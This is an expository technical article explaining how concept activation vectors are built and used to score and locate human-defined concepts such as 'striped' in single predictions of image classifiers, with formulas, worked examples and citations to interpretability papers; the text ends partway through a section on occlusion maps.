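# Concept activation vectors for single examples: relevance scores and location maps

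## Concept activation vectors and what a class-level score leaves out

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept people have a word for, such as "striped" or "lipstick". Researchers build the vector from examples of the concept and use it to examine a trained network without altering it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and a method that uses them, Testing with CAVs (TCAV). TCAV produces one number for each pair of concept and class. For "striped" and "zebra", the number is the share of zebra photographs for which a small shift towards "striped" would raise the network's output for "zebra".

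A score of this kind describes a whole class, but a doctor with one scan or an engineer with one misclassified photograph usually wants to know how the concept affected the model's output for that image, and which region of the image the concept came from. Several research groups have since used the same vector to answer these questions, and their methods all start from the quantities below.

### Layers, activations and feature maps

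An image classifier processes a picture in stages, called layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before it. In a convolutional network, the type that most work on CAVs examines, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called feature maps, one per channel. A channel applies one small filter at every position, so its feature map has large values wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle or a texture like fur. Positions in the grid correspond roughly to positions in the picture. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used network, has 100,352 activations per image (2,048 channels on a 7 × 7 grid), according to *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025). Finally, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

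In an example photograph, $x$, a zebra stands on the left, in a zoo, and a slatted fence runs along the right. We split the network into two parts at a chosen layer $l$. The first part, $f_l$, turns the photograph into the layer's activations, $f_l(x)$, which can be written as one list of numbers. The second part, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the logit of class $k$, here "zebra".

### Making the vector

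To make a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. The striped set may contain fabrics and wallpaper; it does not need to contain zebras or to come from the network's training data. The analyst runs both sets through the first part of the network and records the activations. Kim and colleagues then train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Such a classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the CAV, $v_C$, is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. For any image, the classifier computes

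$$s_C(x) = v_C \cdot f_l(x) + b .$$

The dot product multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the results. The constant $b$, called the bias, sets where the boundary lies. The value $s_C(x)$ is the concept score. If it is positive, the photograph is on the striped side of the boundary, and a larger positive score means it is further from the boundary.

The method needs few examples. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, from an image search engine, to study what a network relied on for "dumbbell", and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tested. Schmalwasser and colleagues advise at least 60. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report in *Explaining Explainability* that the classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy. If accuracy is low, the layer probably does not encode the concept, and the vector means little.

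There is also a simpler recipe, which needs no training. The analyst averages the activations of the striped pictures, averages those of the random pictures, and subtracts:

$$v_C = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{random}} .$$

The two recipes give similar directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared a version of the averaging recipe with a support vector machine, the usual linear classifier, and found cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 across a range of image networks (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The averaging version was 46 times faster on average, and its CAVs changed much less when the random pictures were replaced. When they recomputed the vector for ResNet50 with new random pictures, the averaged CAVs had a mean similarity of 0.82 to one another, compared with 0.40 for the classifier CAVs.

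Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, explain why the directions differ. Training adjusts a classifier's weights to any regularity that helps separate the two sets, including noise and features unrelated to the concept. To measure the effect, the researchers added concepts of their own to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and found each concept's true direction by comparing pairs of images with and without it. In every convolutional layer of the network they tested, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the images better. Direction matters more than separation for explaining single predictions, so the difference of means looks like the better default. Two methods discussed in later sections use it, *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan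 and colleagues, 2026).

Neither recipe guarantees that the vector represents the concept it is labeled with. Nicolson and colleagues showed that a CAV can mix in related concepts, and that it can depend on where the stripes appeared in the example pictures. Even two sets of random pictures will yield a vector. As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

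### From a direction to a class-level score

The concept score depends only on the first part of the network. To bring in the output, Kim and colleagues take the derivative of the logit along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C .$$

They call this quantity conceptual sensitivity. For the zoo photograph, it is how fast the "zebra" logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction. A negative value means the logit would fall.

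The TCAV score is the share of a class's images, $X_k$, for which that rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k} .$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in $X_k$, and $n_k^{+}$ is the number of those with conceptual sensitivity above zero. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every zebra photograph towards "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means there is no consistent direction. The formula uses only the sign of each sensitivity, not its size. The table below uses invented numbers for five zebra photographs, the first of which is the one from the zoo.

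| Photograph | Sensitivity to "striped" | Sensitivity to "grass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (zoo) | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

In the first four photographs, the logit is about 73 to 190 times as sensitive to "striped" as to "grass", yet the two concepts have equal TCAV scores. De Santis and colleagues make the same point with golf balls, where "grass" and "dimples" could receive identical scores although one contributes far more to the prediction.

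Kim and colleagues acknowledged that the score depends only on signs and that one could choose a measure that takes magnitudes into account. One reason to count signs, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*, is that nobody knows in advance what scale the derivatives will have.

The count is also unstable when sensitivities are near zero. In the table, a slightly different CAV could make photograph 5 positive for "striped" and raise the score to 1.0; for "grass", any of the five signs could flip. Adding random examples does not necessarily help. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, but found that the variance of the TCAV score often levels off because images with a sensitivity near zero keep changing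 sign. They recommend averaging the score over several CAVs, each from a modest random set. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute that advice. They use all the examples to make one CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the sensitivity, so that a value near zero counts as about one half. Under their statistical assumptions, one such CAV can match the average of the repeated runs with no more variance. Both methods make the class-level score more reproducible, but it still does not explain any single photograph.

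Schrouff and colleagues reject reporting a single example's sensitivity, such as the zoo photograph's 2.4, without the counting, because the derivative describes the effect of a small hypothetical addition of stripes, while the user wants to know about the stripes already there. If the network is already certain that the photograph shows a zebra, more stripes would change the output very little. The sensitivity would then be close to zero, even if the stripes were the whole reason for the certainty. This flattening of the output is known as saturation.

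Location is missing for a different reason. Written out over grid positions $(i, j)$ and channels $c$, conceptual sensitivity is one long sum,

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \sum_{i,j,c} \frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial F_{ijc}} \, v_{ijc} ,$$

where $F_{ijc}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(i, j)$. Terms from the zebra's flank and terms from the fence go into the same total, and nobody can recover them from it. Methods that map concepts stop before adding up the positions, and they differ in whether the CAV has one weight per channel (a pooled CAV) or a separate weight at each position (a position-sensitive CAV).

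### Three separate questions

For one image, then, there are three things to find out:

1. Does the network detect the concept in this image?
2. Where in the image does it detect the concept?
3. Did the concept affect this output?

The concept score addresses the first question. A concept map, a heatmap of where the network detects the concept, addresses the second. Neither depends on the class under study. The stripes in the zoo photograph are equally present, and in the same places, whether we are studying the class "zebra" or "tiger". The third question does depend on the class and is answered by a concept contribution, the part of one prediction that a method ascribes to the concept relative to some reference point.

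A concept can be present in part of an image without affecting the prediction. In the zoo photograph, a layer may respond to stripes on both the animal and the fence, while only the animal's stripes raise the "zebra" logit. An accurate concept map would highlight both, and would mislead anyone who read it as showing what drove the prediction. A layer may also encode a concept that the rest of the network does not use, and Schrouff and colleagues found that TCAV can still report a significant score in that case.

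Researchers have drawn these distinctions gradually. Nicolson and colleagues, and later Schnoor and colleagues, distinguish whether a network represents a concept from whether it uses the concept to predict. Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to locate concepts in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*. De Santis and colleagues ask for a concept's location and contribution in each image, and want the contributions to average into a class-level result. Elisha and colleagues state the division most plainly. They require a vector for each concept, a function that locates it, and a score for its contribution to a class.

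### What saliency maps supply

Most of these methods borrow from saliency maps, an older family of explanations that colour an image by how much each region mattered for a class. The maps involve no concepts, so if one for "zebra" highlights the animal's flank, the viewer has to guess whether the stripes, the colour or the outline was responsible. Kim and colleagues asked 50 people to judge from such maps which of two concepts had mattered more to a network. The participants were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Two of the mathematical techniques behind the maps are still useful here.

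Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. For class $k$, they average the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions of a channel, which gives that channel a weight, and then add up the weighted feature maps:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial h_{l,k}}{\partial F_{ijc}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c F_{ijc}\Big) .$$

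ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so only evidence for the class remains. The resulting map has the same resolution as the layer (14 × 14 in two of the networks used), and enlarging it to the size of the photograph gives a blurred heatmap. Concept maps are computed in much the same way, but with different weights.

Grad-CAM relies on gradients at the image itself and is therefore exposed to saturation. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with this by looking at more than one point. It requires a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled. For a network output $F$ and the $i$-th input value,

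$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-input network, $F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to the input, although the output is 1 there and 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output.

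That match holds in general. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x') ,$$

a property called completeness. It is what makes an attribution readable as an amount: *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as grounding the meaning of both the size and the sign of the attributions. The amount is always relative to the baseline, however, and a different baseline can give a different answer for the same photograph.

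The formula can also be applied to inputs other than pixels. De Santis and colleagues apply it to the feature maps of a chosen layer, with all-zero feature maps as the baseline. Each activation receives a share of the "zebra" logit, and completeness still holds, meaning that the shares add up to the difference from the baseline's logit. But "striped" is a direction across thousands of activations, and completeness does not determine how much of each share belongs to that direction.

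## Scoring how much a concept contributed to one prediction

A photograph's conceptual sensitivity is a poor measure of how much a concept contributed to the prediction because of saturation.

### How saturation distorts the sensitivity

Suppose a network has a single output, the probability that an image shows a zebra. A sigmoid function turns the logit $z$ into that probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

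A logit of 0 gives an output of 0.5, the neutral value. A logit of 6 gives 0.9975, about 0.5 higher, but the slope there is only about 0.0025, compared with 0.25 at logit 0. The sensitivity to "striped" would therefore be about a hundred times smaller for a photograph with a logit of 6 than for one with a logit of 0.

Kim and colleagues avoid the sigmoid by differentiating the logit, but at the last layer the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, $z = w \cdot a + b$. Its derivative along the CAV is $w \cdot v_C$ for every image, so a photograph gets the same sensitivity with or without stripes. In earlier layers the derivative varies between images, but the logit can still flatten out because of the ReLU units between the layer and the output.

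The sensitivity also depends on the length of the CAV, so doubling the length doubles the value. Researchers usually correct for this by scaling every CAV to length 1, but *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that this scaling can still put concepts in the wrong order. In its example, a layer has two activations, $h_0$ and $h_1$, the output is $10h_0 + h_1$, and the two concept scores are $c_0 = 100h_0$ and $c_1 = h_1$. In terms of the concepts, the output is $0.1c_0 + c_1$, so a unit of $c_1$ matters ten times as much as a unit of $c_0$. Unit-length CAVs reverse this order, giving sensitivities of 10 for $c_0$ and 1 for $c_1$. Dividing the sensitivity for the unscaled CAV by the CAV's squared length gives 0.1 and 1, the correct change in output per unit of concept score. On real networks, Bai and colleagues found little difference between the two scalings, probably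 because training rarely produces such extreme differences in scale.

### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues deal with saturation by applying integrated gradients to the CAV direction, and call the result Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). Let $a = f_l(x)$ be the image's activations at the chosen layer, $a'$ the baseline activations, and $v_C$ the CAV, scaled to length 1. The output $h_k$ is now the probability of class $k$, not the logit.

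The calculation starts with the displacement along the concept, $(a - a') \cdot v_C$. This is the image's concept score minus the baseline's, and it is negative if the image has less of the concept than the baseline. Next comes the derivative of the output along the CAV, averaged over the straight line from $a'$ to $a$. ICS is the product of the two:

$$\text{ICS}_{C,k}(a, a') = \big[(a - a') \cdot v_C\big] \int_0^1 \nabla h_k\big(a' + \alpha (a - a')\big) \cdot v_C \, d\alpha .$$

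In the saturated example, suppose the path runs from logit 0 to logit 6 and the concept causes all of the movement. The sigmoid's average slope along the path is 0.4975 / 6, or about 0.083, which is 34 times the slope at the end. Multiplying this average by the path's length of 6 gives the full rise of 0.4975.

A computer approximates the average from 50 to 100 points on the line, which takes little compute for a small network. With large networks and high-resolution images, the intermediate activations may not all fit in memory at once.

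The formula requires a CAV of length 1. A difference of means usually has some other length, and using it without rescaling multiplies the score by the square of that length.

Because ICS is a product, its sign depends on two things:

| | Output rises with the concept, on average | Output falls with the concept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Image has more of the concept than the baseline** | Positive | Negative |
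| **Image has less of the concept than the baseline** | Negative | Positive |

This is why a concept can have a positive sensitivity and a negative contribution. Adding stripes would raise the "zebra" output, but this image has fewer stripes than the baseline, which lowered the output. Schrouff and colleagues saw this pattern in a network that classifies bars as vertical or horizontal, where the concept "vertical" scored about +50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones. The signs can also differ when the slope at the image is positive but the average slope along the path is negative.

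A negative contribution can therefore mean either that the image lacks something that supports the class or that it contains something that counts against the class. Reporting the displacement next to the score would distinguish the two cases.

### What the baseline stands for

One way to get a baseline is to run a supposedly empty image through the first part of the network and use the resulting activations. Schrouff and colleagues tried black images, white images, random noise and the average of many images, and mostly report results for white images.

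A network's output for a blank image can favour one class. The bar network gave a black image a 62% probability of being vertical and a white image 100%. It classified random noise confidently, sometimes as vertical and sometimes as horizontal. If the baseline is white and the input is a vertical bar that the network recognises with certainty, the probability is about 100% at both ends of the path, so there is almost no change in output to explain.

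The maximum-entropy baseline is neutral by construction. It is the activation closest to the image's own at which the network is undecided. For the last layer of a two-class network, where $h(a) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, that activation lies on the decision boundary, and the shortest way there is straight along $w$:

$$a' = a - z \, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad z = w \cdot a + b .$$

The displacement along the CAV is then $z \, (w \cdot v_C) / \lVert w \rVert^2$. Along the path the logit climbs from 0 to $z$, so the average derivative is $(w \cdot v_C)(\sigma(z) - 0.5)/z$. In the product, $z$ cancels and the integral is gone:

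$$\text{ICS}_C = \left( \frac{w \cdot v_C}{\lVert w \rVert} \right)^2 \big( \sigma(z) - 0.5 \big) .$$

The squared term is the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the class's weights. Squaring makes the score sensitive to a badly estimated CAV. If estimation error halves the cosine, the contribution falls to a quarter of its value.

This worked example uses invented concept names and a layer with two activations, weights $w = (3, 4)$ and no bias. The zoo photograph has activations $(0.4, 0.2)$, so its logit is 2 and its output is 0.881, which is 0.381 above the neutral value of 0.5. The nearest activation with a neutral output is $(0.16, -0.12)$.

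| Concept | CAV | Displacement | Average derivative | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 0) | 0.240 | 0.571 | 0.137 |
| Mane | (0, 1) | 0.320 | 0.762 | 0.244 |
| Black-and-white | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.384 | 0.914 | 0.351 |
| Slatted | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This closed form has a serious weakness as an explanation of single images. At this layer, with this baseline, it depends on the image only through the final output, so any two images with the same output get identical explanations. For example, a second zebra, caked in mud, might have activations $(-0.4, 0.8)$, which put it on the negative side for "striped". Its logit is also 2, so "striped" again gets 0.137.

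Schrouff and colleagues also propose baselines that depend on the concept. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts some amount $\lambda$ of the CAV from the image's activations:

$$a' = a - \lambda v_C .$$

Now the whole displacement lies along the CAV and has length $\lambda$. The average slope over that stretch is the change in output divided by $\lambda$, so the product is simply the change in output:

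$$\text{ICS}_{C,k}(a, a') = h_k(a) - h_k(a - \lambda v_C) .$$

This holds at any layer and for any number of classes. The score is how much the output drops when the concept is subtracted. Computing it requires no gradients, only one more run through the second part of the network.

$\lambda$ is hard to choose. In the worked example with $\lambda = 1$, subtracting "striped" lowers the output by 0.612, while subtracting a nearly irrelevant concept ($w \cdot v_C = 0.1$) lowers it by 0.011. With $\lambda = 100$, both concepts lower it by about 0.88, almost the entire output. Schrouff and colleagues warn that large values make every direction look relevant and small values make none look relevant. They used 100 in one experiment and left the tuning to later work. A suitable value depends on the scale of the layer's activations, so scores obtained with different settings are not comparable.

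The concept-occluding baseline fixes the amount for each image. It subtracts exactly the concept score, $\lambda = s_C(x)$, which moves the activations onto the boundary of the concept classifier. If the concept classifiers in the example have zero bias, the two zebras no longer look alike:

| | Maximum-entropy baseline | Concept-occluding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Zoo zebra: striped | 0.137 | 0.191 |
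| Zoo zebra: mane | 0.244 | 0.112 |
| Muddy zebra: striped | 0.137 | −0.080 |
| Muddy zebra: mane | 0.244 | 0.649 |

For the zoo zebra, changing the baseline reverses the order of the two concepts. For the muddy zebra, the contribution of "striped" turns negative, although the output's sensitivity to "striped" is 0.315 in both photographs. The concept-occluding baseline seems better for explaining one image, because its result depends on how much of the concept the image contains.

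Removing a concept this way sets its score to zero, which means that the classifier cannot decide whether the concept is present, not that the concept is absent. Subtracting twice the score gives an activation with as much of the opposite as the original had of the concept. Schrouff and colleagues found that they could produce such flipped activations with an image that looked identical to the original, and the network's prediction did not change. They conclude that subtracting a CAV does not measure a causal effect. The more direct approach is to generate pairs of images with and without the concept and compare the outputs. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) lists this as a separate method, the Causal Concept Effect.

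### When the contributions add up

In the first worked table, "striped" scores 0.137 and "mane" scores 0.244, which add up to 0.381, the whole rise from neutral. The scores for "striped" and "black-and-white" add up to 0.488, or 128% of the rise, while those for "striped" and "slatted" add up to only 0.137, or 36%.

The geometry explains the difference. Let $\bar{g}$ be the gradient averaged along the path. By the completeness of integrated gradients, the total change in output is $(a - a') \cdot \bar{g}$, while each concept receives

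$$\big[(a - a') \cdot v_C\big] \big[\bar{g} \cdot v_C\big] .$$

These products sum to the total if the CAVs are perpendicular to one another and there are as many of them as the layer has activations. "Striped" and "mane" meet that condition. Fewer perpendicular CAVs are enough if the displacement, or the averaged gradient, can be written as a combination of them. When CAVs are not perpendicular, the same part of the change can count twice or not at all.

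Real sets of concepts almost never satisfy this. A layer with 100,352 activations would need 100,352 perpendicular CAVs, but an analyst typically has only a handful, and they overlap. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS does not satisfy completeness and is unbounded, though they rarely saw a value above 1. A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that the concept accounts for 30% of the decision.

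With the concept-forgetting and concept-occluding baselines, a single concept explains the entire difference between the image and its baseline. But each concept has its own baseline, so the scores for separate concepts need not add up to the effect of removing them together. For the zoo zebra, occluding "striped" lowers the output by 0.191 and occluding "mane" lowers it by 0.112, a total of 0.303, while occluding both at once lowers it by 0.381.

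One response is to make the CAVs perpendicular. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied photographs of celebrities, in which features such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones" often occur together and have very similar CAVs. They trained all the vectors jointly, with a penalty on any overlap:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \beta \, \lVert C C^\top - I \rVert_F^2 .$$

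Here the rows of $C$ are the CAVs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Within 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost perfectly perpendicular to each other, and on average they still separated images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before. Accuracy fell for some concepts, most of all for "young". Good separation is weak evidence that a vector still points the right way, because Pahde and colleagues found that some classifiers separated images better even though their directions were worse.

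Another response is to keep the overlapping vectors and divide the change differently. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) write a layer's activations as a weighted sum of concept vectors and attribute the output to the weights. If the weighted sum reproduces the activations exactly, integrated gradients over the weights satisfy completeness, however much the vectors overlap. In the worked example, the displacement from the maximum-entropy baseline equals −0.187 times the "striped" vector plus 0.533 times the "black-and-white" vector. The contributions become −0.107 and 0.487, which do add up to 0.381. But "striped" now counts against "zebra", although its contribution was previously 0.137.

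Bai and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they compared scoring concepts separately with scoring them jointly. In their example, the output is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. The concepts get similar scores of 1 and 1.09 when scored separately, but −9 and 10 when scored jointly, because raising $c_0$ while holding $c_1$ fixed requires lowering $x_1$ by ten times as much. On real datasets, the separate scores agreed better with human-labeled attributes. This is a reason to prefer them for readability, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful to the network. When concepts are correlated, it may not be possible for scores to have both completeness and an intuitive sign, so a report of contributions needs to state which the analyst preferred.

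### Erasing concepts from one image

Subtracting concepts one at a time can also hide what a prediction depends on. Suppose "striped" and "mane" each contribute 3 of the 6 units of a zebra's logit. Removing either one lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045, while removing both lowers it to 0.5. Each concept looks marginal because the other is enough to keep the output high. The concept-forgetting and concept-occluding baselines do not fix this form of saturation.

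*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by erasing concepts to find two kinds of set for a given image. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts sufficient to keep the predicted class the same when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the predicted class. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set has the same effect. For one image of a ship, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the prediction. The method lists concepts without measuring how much they contributed, and it considers only whether the class changes, not how much the output changes.

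They build their concept vectors from captions rather than example pictures, using CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They average CLIP's representations of captions such as "a photo of a harbour". To explain a different classifier, they translate its activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, erase concepts there, translate the result back, and run the rest of the classifier.

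In their definition, erasing a concept should set its score to zero and leave all other scores unchanged. Plain subtraction does not achieve this when concepts are correlated. In the worked example, "striped" and "black-and-white" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Subtracting "striped" from the zoo zebra changes the activations from $(0.4, 0.2)$ to $(0, 0.2)$. The score for "striped" drops to zero, but the score for "black-and-white" also falls, from 0.44 to 0.12.

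Canizales and colleagues instead compute the smallest change that meets both requirements. With the concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ as the columns of a matrix $C$, the activations after erasing concept $i$ are

$$r = a - (c_i \cdot a) \, C G^{+} e_i, \qquad G = C^\top C .$$

The matrix $G$ holds the dot products between all pairs of concept vectors, $G^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse (a generalised inverse that exists even when the vectors are redundant), and $e_i$ selects the $i$-th column. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the formula reduces to plain subtraction. Otherwise, it adds back what subtraction would have taken from the other concepts.

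For the zoo zebra, the result is $(0, 0.733)$. The score for "striped" is zero and the score for "black-and-white" is still 0.44, but the output rises from 0.881 to 0.949, whereas plain subtraction lowers it to 0.690. The two procedures therefore give opposite answers about whether the stripes helped. Subtraction removes some of the black-and-white colouring along with the stripes, while erasure keeps the colouring by moving the activations in a direction that strongly favours "zebra". Erasure uses the same pseudo-inverse as the joint scoring of Bai and colleagues, and it can reverse signs for the same reason.

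Neither answer is wrong, but plain subtraction can harm a network's accuracy when the aim is to remove only one concept. Erogullari and colleagues showed this with a network that predicts blond hair. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, and often added a white box to the timestamped photographs so that the two marks were correlated. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp CAV made the network only slightly more accurate on timestamped photographs and considerably less accurate on clean ones. With the perpendicular version of the CAV, the network was accurate on both.

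Canizales and colleagues also tried two existing erasure methods. SPLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and drops the unwanted one. On the VGG19 network, the rewriting alone often changed the prediction, so they could not use SPLiCE there. LEACE uses labeled data to find the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, but it is slow when there are many combinations to test. None of the three methods was consistently best at finding a few explanations that covered most images.

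To search for sets, the researchers also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from its original class, because a vocabulary of 300 words has far too many subsets to test. When they checked this by restoring random concepts to sufficient sets, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of cases, depending on the network and the class. The claim that a set is sufficient is therefore only approximate. Claims about contrastive sets are better supported, since the definition of a minimal contrastive set can be simplified in the same way without the assumption.

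A valid set is usually one of several. For photographs that a ResNet18 network correctly classified as cars, one search found an average of 548 sufficient sets and about 1,600 contrastive sets per image. Some explanations are also hard to believe. For example, "fairy" and "coal" were two of the five explanations that applied to the most satellite images of annual crops. The network may have learned something odd, or the caption-based vector for "fairy" may not represent fairies in satellite images, and the erasure test alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

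Erasure also does not always remove the concept from the network being explained. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separate CAVs, which they trained on the classifier's own activations for example images. In images with wheels, the CAV-based strength of "wheels" fell only from 0.92 to 0.79 after they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated the result back. Erasing "ears", which the images did not contain, lowered it to 0.84. If a prediction stays the same after such an erasure, it may still depend on the concept.

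## Mapping where a concept is detected in an image

If the zoo photograph has a positive concept score for "striped", a concept map shows whether the detected stripes are on the zebra, the fence or both. Researchers have made such maps by tracing the score back to the pixels, covering parts of the image, weighting the layer's feature maps, or splitting the score into one share per position.

All of these methods use only the CAV and the first part of the network, $f_l$, so a bright area in any of the maps is not evidence that the stripes raised the "zebra" logit.

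### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A saliency method can explain any number that a network computes, including a concept score. Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, differentiated the score with respect to each pixel $x_{ij}$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_C(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} .$$

The model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here, 400) and reconstructs the image from that list. It has no classes, so there was no logit to explain. Each concept vector was a difference of means, computed from 2,000 face photographs per attribute.

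Plain gradients give speckled maps, so Brocki and Chung filtered the gradients during backpropagation, using two existing rules. The maps for eyebrows and hats highlighted the right places. For "smiling", one rule highlighted the mouth and chin and the other highlighted the teeth and cheeks, although the concept vector was the same. Some of what these maps show therefore comes from the filtering.

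The filtering can also remove a concept from the map completely. Brocki and Chung added a square to some of the photographs, blue in one version and black in another. In both versions the concept score clearly separated photographs with a square from those without, but only the blue square showed up in the map. A possible cause is that both rules, as written, let a gradient through to a pixel only if the gradient times the pixel's value exceeds a threshold, and a black pixel's value is zero.

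Lucieri and colleagues reduce the speckle by repetition. They keep only the activations with the largest CAV weights, using the 90th percentile as the cutoff. Then they add random noise to the image $N = 15$ times and compute the gradient $g^{(n)}_{ij}$ of the remaining activations each time. One version of the map, SmoothGrad-squared, averages the squared gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance:

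$$M^{\text{SQ}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \big(g^{(n)}_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad M^{\text{Var}}_{ij} = M^{\text{SQ}}_{ij} - \bar{g}_{ij}^{\,2} .$$

Here $\bar{g}_{ij}$ is the mean gradient. Neither version keeps the sign, so a pixel that lowers the activations looks the same as one that raises them. VarGrad also assigns zero to any pixel whose gradient is the same in all 15 copies, however large that gradient is. The maps were sparse and scattered, often highlighted shapes other than the one in question, and consistently failed for the concept "bald".

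Layer-wise relevance propagation reaches the pixels by another route. It starts with a value inside the network and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, according to how much each one contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, start at the layer where the CAV was made, with the product of each activation and its CAV weight:

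$$R_{ijc} = v_{ijc} \, F_{ijc} .$$

These products add up to the concept score without its bias, so the heatmap explains that score rather than a class prediction. Such heatmaps mark rulers and band-aids in photographs of skin lesions, and pacemakers in chest X-rays, so nobody has to outline them by hand before retraining a network to ignore them. When a sharp outline is needed, Otsu's method picks a brightness threshold from the heatmap's values.

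The choice of layer and the method of computing the vector both affect how well a concept is located. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), which introduced the framework that Pahde and colleagues extend, located band-aids from an early layer of the VGG16 network, skin markers from a somewhat later one, and rulers from the last convolutional layer. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) compares heatmaps for three kinds of CAV. "Signal" CAVs, which are closely related to the difference of means, located shirt collars in face photographs precisely, while the vectors from two linear classifiers located them less well. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers separate images better but produce vectors with a worse direction.

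Some concepts have no location in an image. Pahde and colleagues give the example of a slight shift in colour or brightness between medical scanners. A heatmap for such a concept may still have bright areas, which a viewer could easily mistake for the concept's location.

### Covering parts of the image

The second approach measures the effect of each region directly. The analyst covers a patch $P$ of the image, runs the first part of the network again, and records how far the concept score falls:

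$$M(P) = s_C(x) - s_C(x \text{ with } P \text{ covered}) .$$

Lucieri and colleagues used black patches 30 pixels wide and moved them in steps of 10 pixels. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 20 positions in each direction, or 400 extra runs. Most pixels lie under nine overlapping patches, which smooths the map. Halving the step would roughly quadruple the number of runs.

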